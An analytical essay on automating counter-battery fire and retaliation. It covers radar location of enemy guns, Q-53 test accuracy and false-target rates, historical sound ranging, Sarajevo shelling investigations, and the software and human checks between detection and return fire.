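# Automated counter-battery fire and retaliation, and their effect on command tempo

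## Interception, counter-battery fire and retaliation

Counter-battery fire is fire aimed at the enemy's guns, mortars or rocket launchers. Armies first organised it on a large scale in the First World War, when both sides hid their guns behind hills and ridges and had to work out where the other's shells were coming from. Radars can now locate the source within seconds, and software can pass its position to a gun or launcher. Planners have also considered automated systems for nuclear and cyber forces that would find the source of an attack and start the reply.

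When a howitzer fires, a radar on the other side may detect the shell in flight, track it for part of its path and calculate its point of origin. The estimate goes to a fires cell, a headquarters team that checks targets. A fire direction centre then converts the location into settings for the weapon, and the battery shoots. Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, gives rough times for such an exchange in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). A rocket takes about a minute to reach a target 50 kilometres away. Checking the detection, keeping the rocket clear of friendly aircraft, getting approval and sending the order take another one to two minutes at best. If the enemy crew has driven off by then, the rocket lands on an empty firing point.

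A machine can perform or speed up nearly every step in that exchange, so the question is which steps it may take alone. Few people object to a computer calculating where a shell came from, because the calculation itself harms nobody. Approving a response, however, determines whether a particular piece of ground comes under fire. How much that decision matters depends on the kind of response.

### Three responses to an attack

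Interception stops the incoming weapon without striking whoever launched it. Patriot, the U.S. Army's air and missile defence system, and Aegis, the Navy's equivalent for ships, both work this way. Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, traces both to the 1980s in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He explains that such systems have an automatic mode because a large raid would overwhelm human operators.

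Counter-battery fire targets the weapon that fired, or the organisation behind it, to prevent further fire. British Artillery in World War 2's *Artillery Intelligence and Counter-Battery* reproduces NATO's definition, which covers fire for "destroying or neutralizing the enemy's fire support system". Neutralising a battery means silencing it for a time, whether or not its guns survive.

Retaliation is meant to punish the attacker or deter another attack. Its target may be the gun that fired, or a distant airfield or computer network. (Lawyers use "reprisal" more narrowly, for an otherwise unlawful act meant to pressure an enemy into obeying the law again.) The difference between retaliation and counter-battery fire is easy to see when the enemy gun has already left. Shelling the empty position won't prevent that gun's next shot, so counter-battery fire no longer serves its purpose, but a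 commander who wants to punish the enemy can still attack another target.

Counter-battery fire and retaliation differ in what people intend, but a machine following a rule has no intent. Automatic retaliation therefore means any strike launched under rules set earlier, without a new human decision, against the source of an attack. The officer who wrote the rule may have wanted only to silence mortars, but the people being shelled cannot see that and may well take the strike as punishment.

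Strikes on the point of origin raise difficulties that interception mostly avoids. An interceptor targets an object already in flight, usually in airspace the defender is watching. Return fire lands on ground that somebody else holds, where people who had nothing to do with the attack may be standing. Radar helps little with this problem. Ezekannagha points out that the Q-53, the U.S. Army's main radar for the task, shows where a weapon was when it fired, but not what surrounds that position or whether the weapon is still there. The enemy may also retaliate. Interception destroys a rocket, but shelling the launch site may kill its crew and give the survivors a new reason to fire.

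Interception, like return fire, can kill bystanders, even when a human approves it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, facing Iranian gunboats and what they took for an attacking aircraft, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 civilians on board. Work blames the shootdown on the ship's commanders being overloaded and thinks better automation might have prevented it.

American officials seem to have been more willing to automate defence against incoming weapons than the search for launchers on the ground. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying weapon meant to find ballistic missile launchers that fired and then drove away. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything whose signature matched an entry in its library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders kept it out of service. According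 to Work, they feared that it was too likely to hit the wrong thing and that this risk would grow with the area and length of the search. A data link could have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack. This is only one programme, and money played some part in the decision, but the worry about what else might be in the search area applies directly to automatic return fire.

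### Reactive and proactive counterfire

American soldiers usually say "counterfire" where others say "counter-battery fire". KVBK's *Counterfire Operations Against Peer Competitors* notes that NATO treats counterfire as one part of counter-battery fire, while the U.S. definition makes counterfire the wider term and includes fire against mortars. Here the two terms mean the same thing.

Reactive counterfire answers weapons that have just fired, while proactive counterfire strikes before they fire. The U.S. Army's *Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2015) lists ammunition stores, fire direction centres, forward observers and drone launch sites among the proactive targets, and describes the whole activity as "nothing more than targeting". According to the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *Counterfire at the Corps and Division*, a corps mostly handles proactive counterfire and the divisions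 under it mostly handle reactive counterfire.

Reactive counterfire needs automation more than proactive counterfire does, because time is short. It is also easier to automate, because a machine can recognise the enemy's shot as a trigger. Proactive counterfire has no such trigger, so somebody has to judge from intelligence which weapons matter and where they are likely to be. Ezekannagha also sees reactive counterfire as the clearest place to introduce artificial intelligence.

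But it is not always best to return fire immediately. British commanders in the Second World War chose between an active policy of attacking hostile batteries as they found them and a silent policy of recording their positions for later. *Target Acquisition & Counter Battery* (British Artillery in World War 2) explains that a battery under attack would probably move, and the British would then have to find it again. Before an offensive, it could be better to leave the enemy guns alone and then hit them all at once. Automatically returning fire at every detection would lose that surprise.

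### What the person does

People can control an automatic response in three ways. They can approve each shot before the machine fires, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". They can supervise a system that acts unless they stop it, which puts them "on the loop". Or they can set the rules beforehand and leave the system to respond when the conditions occur. This last way is a form of advance delegation, which means giving other people or a machine permission, before an attack, to respond under stated conditions.

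Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes are examples of supervision. Work's example of rules set beforehand is CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979. Once a crew had anchored and activated it, the mine listened for hostile submarines and fired a torpedo at any it detected, with no further human involvement. It did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields lay. No civilian objects shared its depth, whereas very few areas on land are that empty.

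In U.S. Army artillery, much of the decision to fire follows rules that officers set in advance, even where a soldier gives the final order. Staff match targets to weapons using an approved table called an attack guidance matrix. The Army also allows a "quickfire channel", in which a radar sends its detections straight to the battery's fire-control computer and skips the headquarters in between. It tells units to put controls in place so that they still carry out clearance of fires, the check that friendly troops, aircraft and protected places are out of the way.

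Participants in the debate on autonomous weapons disagree about whether setting the rules is enough on its own. Some insist that meaningful human control requires the ability to intervene at any step. Work disagrees, citing the CBU-105 bomb, which releases 40 small munitions that each find and attack an armoured vehicle within seconds. He argues that requiring approval for each munition would take 40 operators, and that a blanket requirement could push commanders back to less precise weapons. He considers a human decision to start the sequence sufficient, provided the person knows how the weapon behaves, what the target is and whether civilians are near it.

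His example is persuasive for the bomb, where somebody chose a group of vehicles shortly before release. It is less persuasive for automatic return fire, where the officer approves a type of event, perhaps days ahead, and the enemy's choice of firing position determines where the shells land. The officer cannot know who will be living or sheltering nearby, which is the kind of knowledge Work's principle requires. Tight limits on where and when the rule applies would reduce this uncertainty, much as the deep sea did for CAPTOR.

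None of this requires machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. An ordinary computer could run a fully automatic response as simple as "If the radar traces a shell to this zone and no friendly unit is within a kilometre, fire six rounds." CAPTOR used pattern matching against a type of sound. Machine learning is used elsewhere in the process, for instance in current Army software that combines sensor reports and ranks possible targets.

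### How the human steps disappeared

When guns fired at targets in plain view, nobody needed a special method to find them. Indirect fire, in which the crew and the target cannot see each other, made one necessary. In 1900, during the South African War, a British officer in a balloon directed a 6-inch gun against three Boer guns that the British could not see from the ground, and silenced them over two days. By 1914 aircrews were doing similar work with Morse code, signal lamps and coloured flares. It took about ten minutes from finding a battery to landing effective fire on it, which British Artillery in World War 2 takes to be a figure for ideal conditions.

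Flash-spotting removed the need for an observer who could see the gun. Soldiers at three or more posts measured the direction of a muzzle flash, or of its glow on the clouds, and reported it to a plotting centre, where the lines crossed at the gun. A flash lasts about a twentieth of a second, and it was hard to make sure that everyone had seen the same one. During the First World War the British built a switchboard to check this, though people still did all the observing and plotting. Each post pressed a key at the moment of the flash, and if the lights on the switchboard came on together, the posts were watching the same battery.

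Sound ranging replaced the human ear with microphones. The sound of a gun reaches microphones in different places at slightly different times, and operators can calculate the gun's position from these differences. The physicist Lawrence Bragg set up the first British section in 1915, but poor microphones gave him inconsistent results well into 1916, according to Acoustics Today (2020). William Tucker, a corporal in the unit, then developed a microphone that responded to the low boom of the gun and barely to the crack of the passing shell. Every British section had it by September 1916, and they could eventually locate a gun to within 25 to 50 metres under normal conditions, according to Roads to the Great War's *The Advent of Sound Ranging Technology* (2018).

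John E. Goodwin, writing for Warfare History Network, quotes a German order that forbade batteries to fire alone in quiet sectors because English sound ranging was so good. The noise of many guns firing together could swamp the recording.

Much of the work was still manual in the Second World War. A soldier in a forward post had to hear the gun and switch on the recorder. Others read the trace, corrected it for wind and temperature, and laid fine strings across a board to find the crossing point. In north-west Europe the British usually took 12 to 15 minutes to return fire after the enemy's first shot. The ten minutes of 1914 is not quite the same measurement, but the comparison gives little sign that the reply had become faster in thirty years. The army could, however, find more guns. According to *British Artillery in World War 2*, sound ranging located 15,777 hostile batteries and flash-spotting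 4,221 in Italy and north-west Europe during the second half of the war.

Radar could locate a mortar from one place, without a line of posts or microphones. According to InfoAge's *A Silver Anniversary Fire Finder History*, the British began experiments in 1943, and an American programme followed at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, in 1944. Mortars were the first targets because their bombs follow a high, nearly symmetrical curve that is easy to trace back to the ground. The early sets had to track the bomb, which was a serious weakness. Green Archer, a British radar of about 1960, did not need to. The operator switched the beam between two fixed angles and noted where the bomb crossed each, and a simple calculation gave the mortar's position.

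In the 1970s programmable calculators replaced the strings and plotting boards used in sound ranging. By the early 1980s the American Firefinder radars, the Q-36 and Q-37, could also trace the flatter paths of shells and rockets. *Tactical Employment of Field Artillery Target Acquisition Assets* defines their main task as finding weapons quickly and accurately enough "to permit immediate engagement". By 2014 the U.S. Army had also fitted digital fire control to its howitzers and several of its mortars (U.S. Army, 2014). Software now calculates the aim, sensors measure which way the barrel points, and on weapons with powered drives the barrel moves into position without a soldier turning a wheel.

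In each of these changes, machines took over a task of sensing, calculating or moving. The work left to people is mostly judging whether the detection is real, whether the ground and the air are clear, and whether to reply at all. Automating that work as well raises two questions. The first is whether a machine can respond well enough, which means hitting the right place before the enemy leaves and holding fire when a strike would be unlawful or foolish. The second is how automation would affect command tempo, the rate at which commanders must make decisions and the time they have for each. A machine that answers a mortar in seconds saves time on that mortar, but it may not give the commander more time an hour later, because the enemy also reacts and a faster reply may bring the next decision sooner.

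## How machines locate the source of an attack

A weapon-locating radar finds a gun indirectly, by measuring part of the shell's path. Software then uses physics and a map to estimate the gun's position. The error in that estimate depends on the weapon, the range and the terrain between the radar and the gun.

### From the shell back to the gun

The Q-53 radar has a flat panel of many small transmitters and receivers. Small differences in the timing of their signals steer the beam, which can sweep a quarter of the horizon while the panel stays still. The panel can also rotate to cover all directions, but at shorter range. The beam runs just above the terrain to detect projectiles as they rise.

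When something crosses the beam, the radar measures its distance, direction and height repeatedly over the next few seconds. Software discards tracks that do not resemble an object in free flight, such as those of most aircraft, and fits a curve to the measurements that remain. Once a shell has left the barrel, two main forces shape that curve. Gravity pulls the shell down, and air resistance slows it, roughly in proportion to the square of its speed through the air. Wind matters because it changes that speed. In symbols, the shell's acceleration is

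a = g − k |v − w| (v − w)

where g is gravity, v is the shell's velocity and w is the wind's. The number k depends on the density of the air and on the shell's shape and weight. The software cannot know in advance which shell it is dealing with, so it has to assume a value for k or estimate one from the track. Rockets are harder, because the equation holds only after the motor has burned out.

The software then traces the curve backwards in small time steps until it meets the ground, which gives the point of origin. It takes the height of the ground from a digital map. Before digital maps existed, the operator calculated a position, read its height off a paper map and recalculated until the position and height agreed. Tracing the curve forwards gives the point of impact, which the army uses to warn people there.

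Small tracking errors can shift the estimated position of a gun by tens of metres. Suppose the radar first tracks a shell 1,000 metres above the gun, climbing at 45 degrees, and, for simplicity, treat its path as a straight line. The shell is then about 1,414 metres from the gun. If the radar's estimate of the path's direction is wrong sideways by 0.02 radian, a little over one degree, the estimated position is 1,414 × 0.02, or about 28 metres, too far left or right. The same error in steepness moves it about 40 metres along the ground, because the path meets the ground at a slant. If the map's ground height is also wrong by 20 metres, that adds about 20 metres.

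Flatter paths make the estimated origin more sensitive to these errors. For a shell climbing at 20 degrees and first tracked at the same height, the same error in steepness moves the estimated origin about 170 metres, and the same error in the map moves it 55 metres. This is one reason early radars worked only against mortars.

The straight line also leaves out gravity. If the shell in the first example is travelling at 300 metres a second when the radar picks it up, that omission alone puts the estimated gun position about 90 metres too far back. Fitting a curve removes this error, and averaging many measurements reduces the random ones. Averaging does not correct errors in the map or in the radar's record of its own position and heading, because they affect every measurement in the same way.

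### Accuracy in tests

Target location error is the distance between a target's estimated position and its true one. The best public figures for the Q-53 come from the *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015) by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. The Army required an error of no more than 30 metres, or 0.3 per cent of the range, when the radar watched a 90-degree sector. At 34 kilometres, the longest range the Army specified for artillery, 0.3 per cent is about 100 metres. The limits for the rotating mode were looser, at 75 metres or 1 per cent of the range for artillery and rockets.

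In June 2015 soldiers operated the radar at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona while gun crews fired 1,542 shells, mortar bombs and rockets. The radar met the accuracy limits in most conditions, but not when artillery fired in volleys. DOT&E measured the error as a median, so half of the locations were off by more than the figure it reported. The radar works faster and from much farther away than the sound rangers of the First World War did, but its required accuracy is similar to theirs.

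The radar must detect a shell before it can locate the weapon that fired it. The Army required the radar to detect 85 per cent of projectiles that arrived one at a time, and it met or came close to that. It performed much worse against mortars firing in volleys. Half of the bombs in those volleys followed the previous one by less than two seconds, and the radar could merge several into one large object, which the software might then class as an aircraft. In that case it reported no target. Volley fire is a standard technique in many armies, so an enemy could benefit from this weakness without knowing about it.

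Another failure came from a calculation error in the software, which used a terrain map to decide how low to aim the beam. Across mountainous ground, the error could build up until the beam was too high and most shells passed under it. The fault was present in 18 of the 188 enemy fire missions in the test. Engineers had already found it and were testing a fix.

The radar also had to report which kind of weapon had fired. It labelled projectiles as mortar bombs by default, so it correctly identified every mortar fired singly but often misidentified shells and rockets as mortar bombs. These errors matter for an automatic response because staff choose how much to fire, and with what, partly according to the type of weapon they are firing at.

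### Microphones and gunshot detectors

An enemy with suitable receivers can pick up a radar's signal and attack the radar, so crews limit how long they transmit. Microphones give off no signal, and they also work when a shell flies too low for a radar to track.

Acoustic systems still rely on sound ranging, so their accuracy depends on precise timing. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, or 3.4 metres in a hundredth of a second. If two microphones are one kilometre apart, a timing error of a hundredth of a second tilts the calculated direction by 0.0034 radian, which is 34 metres at a gun ten kilometres in front of them. An uncorrected crosswind of five metres a second causes a larger error, shifting the gun's apparent position by nearly 150 metres. The sound also takes almost half a minute to arrive, and by then a fast crew may have finished firing.

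Gunshot detectors apply the same method to rifles, with a small cluster of microphones on a vehicle, a mast or a soldier's shoulder. A supersonic bullet makes a crack as it passes, and the blast from the muzzle usually arrives a moment later. The direction of the blast gives the bearing, and software can estimate the distance from the delay between the two sounds. In a town, echoes off buildings can confuse both measurements. The measurements are also harder to make when a silencer muffles the blast, or when the bullet is slower than sound and makes no crack.

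Acoustic sensors and radars are useful checks on each other because they fail for different reasons. Thunder or a quarry blast can sound like a gun, but few such sources also send an object through the air on a ballistic curve for a radar to track.

### False locations

A radar can also report a gun where nobody has fired. DOT&E calls this a false target and found that it could happen with nothing known to be in the air, or when the software took an aircraft for a shell. The Army's limit was one false target per 12 hours of transmitting. The results by mode were:

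| Radar mode | False targets per 12 hours, 2014 | False targets per 12 hours, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating, 360 degrees | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Normal, 90 degrees | 20.6 | 0.7 |
| Short-range, 90 degrees | 32.3 | 6.6 |

*Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar System* (DOT&E, 2014) gave the 2014 results as one reason for judging the radar "not operationally effective". Software changes brought a large improvement within a year. These figures are more than ten years old, and the Army planned further fixes, so current radars may do better.

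In a 2015 test of the Q-53 radar, one radar in short-range mode reported 23 false targets in 1.8 hours, and nobody established why. Waiting for a second or third detection before firing might have offered little protection during such a burst. Another radar, near a Marine Corps air station, produced six false targets per 12 hours in normal mode. DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* (2015), a shorter summary of the same test, gives activity at the air station as the likely cause, although the full report cautions that the data could not link individual false targets to aircraft.

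Operators could not tell a false target from a real one when the radar presented both the same way. Requiring a person to approve each shot is therefore a weaker safeguard than it might appear, unless that person has information from a source other than the radar.

A given false-target rate matters more when real attacks are rare. If a radar produces f false locations a day and correctly detects r real firings a day, the share of its reports that are false is f ÷ (f + r).

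If a good radar reports one false location every ten days, f is 0.1. On a battlefield with 500 real firings a day, the false share is 0.1 ÷ 500.1, or about 0.02 per cent. If every report triggered a strike, about one strike in 5,000 would answer an attack that never happened. On a quiet border with one real attack a year, the same radar would produce about 37 false locations and one true one annually, so about 97 per cent of its reports would be false.

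The assumption of one false location every ten days favours the radar. A radar that only just met the Army's limit and transmitted around the clock would produce two a day, which is 20 times as many. At that rate, false locations would still make up only 0.4 per cent of the radar's reports on the battlefield, but on the border there would be some 730 of them for each real attack.

The same radar can be good enough for automatic fire in a major war but unfit for it during a tense peace. A mistaken strike could also do the most political damage on a quiet border, since it might start the fighting.

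Adding a second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose two radars each produce one false location every ten days, and the system responds only when both report within a minute of each other. By chance alone, that would happen about once in 200 years. In practice the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because two radars of the same type run the same software and may track the same aircraft. Requiring two reports also means missing more shells. If each radar detects 85 per cent of shells and their misses are unrelated, both will detect only 72 per cent. The Army accepts this kind of trade-off in its C-RAM system, which warns bases of incoming rockets, artillery and mortars and can require detections from at least two sensors.

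### What a correct location leaves unknown

Ezekannagha, writing for the Lieber Institute, described the limits of even a perfect location. The gun may have left, depending on how quickly its crew can move it, and civilians may be nearby. The location also doesn't show who fired or on whose orders. Return fire can also miss a correctly located target, as it did in 2006 when Israeli shells hit homes in Beit Hanoun, Gaza.

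All of these gaps appeared at Koševo Hospital in Sarajevo during the Bosnian War, when Bosnian Serb forces surrounded the city and the mainly Muslim army of the Bosnian government held most of it. The evidence is in the trial judgement against Serb commander Stanislav Galić at the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In January 1993, a British sergeant who arrived at the hospital early with a fuel delivery saw government soldiers there firing a mortar from the back of a truck. On other visits, soldiers kept him outside while he heard firing, and he found no trace of it when they let him in. A British officer also reported that five mortar bombs were fired from the hospital grounds and that Serb fire hit the hospital thirty minutes later.

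A radar could have located that truck correctly every time. But an immediate automatic reply would have shelled the grounds of a working hospital, and a reply half an hour later would probably have missed the truck as well.

The location would not have shown who was responsible either. The commander of the government corps in the city testified that he had given no order to fire from civilian buildings and knew of nobody in the corps who had. A UN officer believed a mobile mortar unit under a radical part of the army might have been acting outside the normal chain of command. Punishing the corps for such a unit's fire might not have changed what the unit did.

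Real mortar fire also served as cover for attacks that were not aimed at the mortars. Carl Harding, a UN military observer, found that anti-tank rounds had struck high on the hospital building, where they could not have hit a mortar on the ground. The judges accepted that mortars at the hospital may have provoked counter-fire, but could not establish which casualties it caused. They also found that Serb forces had at times targeted the hospital buildings themselves.

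### Decoys and provocation

A weapon-locating radar detects the projectile, so a wooden gun that may deceive a camera won't work against it. To deceive the radar, an enemy has to transmit a signal that imitates a shell's echo or launch something that flies like a shell. The easiest way is to set up a real mortar, for example beside a school, fire once and leave. The radar would then locate the firing point correctly, and the mistake would lie in the rule that treats any firing point as a proper target.

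A third party can set two armies against each other by shelling one from the other's territory. A militia could do this to make a ceasefire fail. Reducing the number of false targets a radar reports would not prevent this, because the shot is real, and a second radar would only confirm it. Analysts face a similar problem when they trace a cyberattack to a computer that the attacker has hijacked.

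Automation makes this kind of provocation more reliable. A provocateur has to guess whether one mortar bomb will be enough to make a human commander respond, but if the response follows a fixed rule, he may be able to learn from a few trial shots what triggers it and how heavy it will be.

A side that has killed civilians can also easily make the false claim that its enemy shelled its own people to win sympathy. If it is uncertain where the fire came from, outsiders may be unable to refute the claim for years.

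### The Markale market shell

Shortly after noon on 5 February 1994, an explosion in Sarajevo's Markale market killed more than 60 people and injured more than 140. The Bosnian Serb army denied responsibility and accused the government side of staging the massacre. Investigators had no measured flight path, so they had to reconstruct one from the crater, the fragments and the tail fin embedded in the ground.

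Investigators found the direction fairly easily, though not on their first attempts. Local experts measured the marks around the crater and concluded that a 120 mm mortar bomb had come from 18 degrees east of north, plus or minus five degrees. The UN's measurements that day were less consistent. One team got 35 degrees, one officer made a mathematical error that invalidated his result, and another got 25 degrees. Further UN measurements about a week later agreed with the local experts, and the UN report's final estimate was 18.5 to 23.6 degrees. A commander who had retaliated that afternoon using the UN's first figure would have aimed some 700 metres to one side at the distance of the front line.

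Distance was much harder to determine. A mortar crew controls range with the angle of the tube and with extra charges attached to the bomb, so a bomb that lands steeply may have come from near or far. Firing tables in the ICTY judgement show that a 120 mm bomb launched at 85 degrees travels at most 275 metres with one extra charge and more than 1,160 metres with six. The UN investigators also considered their measurements of the angle of descent unreliable, because soldiers had dug out the tail-fin before anybody measured it properly. They could say only that the mortar was between 300 and 5,551 metres away.

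Along that bearing, the government army's front line was about 2,300 metres from the market and the Serb front line about 2,600. The possible firing positions formed a strip more than five kilometres long that crossed ground held by both armies. Both had 120 mm mortars, and the UN report concluded that either side could have fired the bomb.

At Galić's trial, experts for both sides considered how deep the bomb's tail-fin had gone into the ground, which the earlier investigations had ignored. The explosion pushes the tail-fin backwards at about 150 metres a second, so the fin must have been travelling faster than that to end up in the ground. A faster bomb needs a larger charge, which also carries it farther.

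A defence expert first rejected the idea that a mortar bomb had caused the explosion, because he calculated that the bomb would have needed to hit at 529 metres a second, which no known mortar can achieve. His calculation assumed that the ground was solid concrete. When the court confronted him with evidence of a thin layer of asphalt over gravel, his figure fell to about 268 metres a second, close to what a 120 mm mortar bomb can reach when fired from higher ground.

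The majority of the judges then made assumptions that favoured the defence, including that the fin had penetrated only 10 centimetres of soil and stones. To do so, the fin would have needed a speed of 57 metres a second after the explosion, which meant the bomb had struck at 207 metres a second. The smallest charge that could produce this impact speed, fired from the hills to the north-east, would have carried the bomb about 3.6 kilometres even at the steepest angle of descent the evidence allowed, placing the firing point a kilometre beyond the Serb front line. The majority concluded beyond reasonable doubt that the bomb came from Serb-held territory, and dismissed the suggestion that government forces had shelled their own civilians as unreasonable and contrary to the facts. One judge, Rafael Nieto-Navia, dissented on the source of fire.

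The majority's calculation is careful and leaves a wide margin, but it depends on the depth of the hole the tail-fin made. Only the local team measured that depth, on the day after the explosion.

People who had examined the same crater continued to disagree. Detektor's *Karadzic Serious Dilemmas About Markale Investigation* (2012), from a Bosnian news site that covers war crimes trials, reports that an investigator named Ruchel personally believed the Muslim forces had "targeted themselves", although the results could not confirm it. According to Detektor's *Karadzic Three Thousand Grenades a Day* (2010), the Irish officer John Hamill, who had measured the crater for the UN, testified that the fire came from Serb positions. In Detektor's *Mladic Grenade Firing Directions* (2013), Mirza Sabljica, one of the local ballistics experts, says that the investigations could determine the direction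 of fire but not the distance, and that his team never named an army.

Governments and armies acted before the dispute ended. ICTY's *Case No. IT-98-29-T* records that a Total Exclusion Zone came into force in the city after the explosion, and that the agreement on heavy weapons dates from the same month. The Galić judgement came almost ten years later, in December 2003.

A radar that had tracked the bomb could have settled much of this within seconds. If the mortar was a kilometre behind the Serb line, even a 100-metre error would not have placed it on the wrong side of the line. The radar could not have shown whether the crew meant to hit the market. Hamill thought that hitting it with a single bomb, without ranging shots, would have been a fluke. The majority found that the crew had aimed at the market deliberately, partly because 10 to 12 mortar bombs had fallen around it in the previous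 four months, and a crew that has already recorded a target can hit it with one shot.

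## From location to return fire

A radar's report of a gun's location passes through several computers and headquarters before anyone fires back. Most steps can't start until the previous one finishes, so their times add up. In the 50-kilometre example from Ezekannagha's April 2026 Lieber Institute analysis, the flight takes about a minute and everything else takes at best one to two minutes, so the return fire lands two to three minutes after detection.

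Automation can shorten only the time before launch, because the distance and the rocket's speed determine the flight time. A howitzer shell also takes roughly a minute to reach a target 20 kilometres away. The U.S. Army has no fixed time standard for counterfire, since the time available depends on when the enemy crew leaves.

### The radar report

The radar has to be transmitting when the enemy fires, and often it isn't. The U.S. Army's 2015 manual sets a general limit of two minutes of continuous transmission when the enemy can detect the signal. A crew that transmitted for two minutes in every ten would catch only about one in five single shots fired at random times. The manual therefore recommends switching the radar on for planned events likely to draw fire, such as an air assault. Otherwise, someone already under fire has to alert the radar crew, who can then catch only the later shells.

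Once the radar has a location, that location's priority depends on zones that officers have drawn on the digital map. The radar can store up to 1,000 zones, each with three to six corners.

| Zone | What it covers | What the radar sends |
|---|---|---|
| Critical friendly zone | A friendly unit or place whose loss would endanger the mission | A Priority 1 call for fire on any weapon whose shell is heading there |
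| Call-for-fire zone | Ground where the commander expects enemy guns | A Priority 2 call for fire, which the commander can raise to Priority 1 |
| Artillery target intelligence zone | Enemy ground that the commander wants to watch closely | A target report, with no request to fire |
| Censor zone | Usually the ground around friendly guns | Nothing |

A call for fire is a standard-format request for a strike. For a critical friendly zone, the radar generates this request automatically unless the operator overrides it. *Target Acquisition and IEW Systems*, an appendix to an older Army manual, suggests drawing these zones around helicopter landing sites, refuelling points and places where troops are breaching an obstacle.

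Suppose an enemy gun fires at a refuelling point inside such a zone. The software predicts where the shell will land, finds that the spot is inside the zone and puts the request at the front of the queue. If the same gun fired at an empty hillside from ground outside every zone, the report on it would get a lower priority. In a collection from the Modern War Institute (2025), Jules Hurst advises defence officials to use rules-based software of this kind whenever it does the job as well as machine learning.

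The rules depend on the zones being kept up to date. If a unit moves on and nobody deletes its critical friendly zone, shells falling on an empty field will still produce the most urgent requests. A censor zone is riskier, because the radar ignores every weapon inside it, even an enemy gun that is shelling a critical friendly zone. According to the manual, officers should use censor zones with great care.

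Requests go to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the software American forces use to plan and control fire. ALSA (1995), an American centre that writes guidance for all the armed services, described automatic coordination of every request, from short-range mortar missions to long-range missiles. The first version had just been through an operational test with the 1st Cavalry Division at Fort Hood, Texas. Carpenter (2013), in *The evolution of fires*, calls AFATDS the hub that performs the checks and coordination a fire mission needs. Both descriptions come from inside the American military and explain what the software is for, but neither is evidence of how reliably it works.

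### Checking the target

The fires cell receives the location and suspected weapon type and must decide whether they describe a real enemy gun. Software first compares the new report with earlier ones. If two radars have tracked the same shell, it should merge their reports into one target. Otherwise, the army may fire twice at one gun. But if the software merges reports too readily, it can treat two guns 100 metres apart as one target, and one of them may escape.

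A soldier then judges whether the report is plausible, for example by checking whether intelligence places enemy guns in the area and whether anyone has reported a shell landing. This may take only seconds when reports are rare, but a heavy bombardment can overwhelm the team. Suppose ten reports arrive each minute and the team can check eight. After 15 minutes, 30 reports are waiting. A new one without priority will wait almost four minutes, by which time many guns will have moved.

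Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, expect the same problem when software searches satellite images and produces thousands of possible targets. All three worked at the U.S. Army War College. They propose a controller that decides which human checks each target needs. It weighs four things:

- how much risk the commander will accept
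- how confident the software is that the target exists
- how suitable the proposed weapon is
- how likely the strike is to hit friendly troops or civilians

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A confidence score of 0.7 might count as partly "moderate" and partly "high", and the controller would blend the rules for both. A person would still authorise every strike, but a clear detection in a desperate fight might skip the early checks, while a doubtful one would wait for an analyst.

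The confidence score can be high even when the software is wrong. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that image software makes mistakes on scenes unlike its training examples, such as half-hidden vehicles in winter when it was trained on exposed ones in summer. If the score is high in such a case, the controller would skip the check when it was most needed. The officer at the end would then be the first person to look at the target, with only a short time to find the mistake.

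Hurst sets a stricter test for letting software that identifies objects run unsupervised. The likely harm from a mistake should be small compared with the benefit, or reversible, or an operator should be able to limit the risk with control measures. An artillery strike is irreversible and may do great harm, so return fire would have to rely on control measures, such as tight limits on place and time.

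### Clearing the ground and the air

The next check, clearance of fires, requires the positions of the gun and target, the path between them, and current information on friendly troops, aircraft and protected places. It results in permission to continue, a delay or a refusal.

AFATDS compares the mission with lines and areas that officers have marked on the map, some of which forbid or restrict fire. It also helps track friendly units, according to AFCEA's *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*. Even so, leaders usually confirm the result with airspace managers and other members of the fires cell. Lowrance and colleagues think this is because leaders doubt that the software has the latest information.

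Software can compare coordinates instantly and still clear a dangerous shot if the position reports are out of date. A jet flying at 200 metres a second travels 12 kilometres in a minute, so a minute-old report is a poor guide to where it is now. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second covers 600 metres in the same time.

Data can also be wrong from the start. In Afghanistan in December 2001, an American controller changed the battery in his GPS receiver, which then displayed its own position in place of the target's. He passed those coordinates to a bomber, and the bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. Software could have stopped that strike only if it had the location of the controller's team.

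Errors in the other direction are less visible. If the software wrongly shows an aircraft in the way, the battery waits and the enemy leaves. Airspace often causes delays because the fires cell cannot clear it alone. Ezekannagha finds the delays worst when airspace is crowded and information about it is spread across several systems or updated by hand.

### Choosing a weapon and approving the mission

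AFATDS matches the target to a weapon using the commander's guidance, the range and the weapons available, then proposes a battery, type of ammunition and number of rounds. Boutelle, who managed the programme at the time, and Filak explain in *AFATDS* (1996) that the guidance also ranks the targets, so that available weapons go to the important ones. According to FAS's *Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, requests move through the chain of headquarters, and the software looks for the most effective weapon at the lowest level.

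Choosing the best weapon for each target separately can give a poor result overall. Suppose a rocket launcher and a howitzer are both free, and the software assigns the launcher to the first target because it is slightly better suited. A second target then appears that only the launcher can reach. If the software had assigned the howitzer to the first target, the army could have hit both. Computers handle this kind of allocation well when both targets are known, but in reactive counterfire the next target is usually still unknown.

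An officer then approves, changes or rejects the proposal. This may take seconds if commanders have delegated the authority to a nearby officer, but it takes longer if the request has to go through several headquarters or the radio network is failing. Lowrance and colleagues want many officers at every level of command to hold this authority, so that a busy fires cell can pass missions to another.

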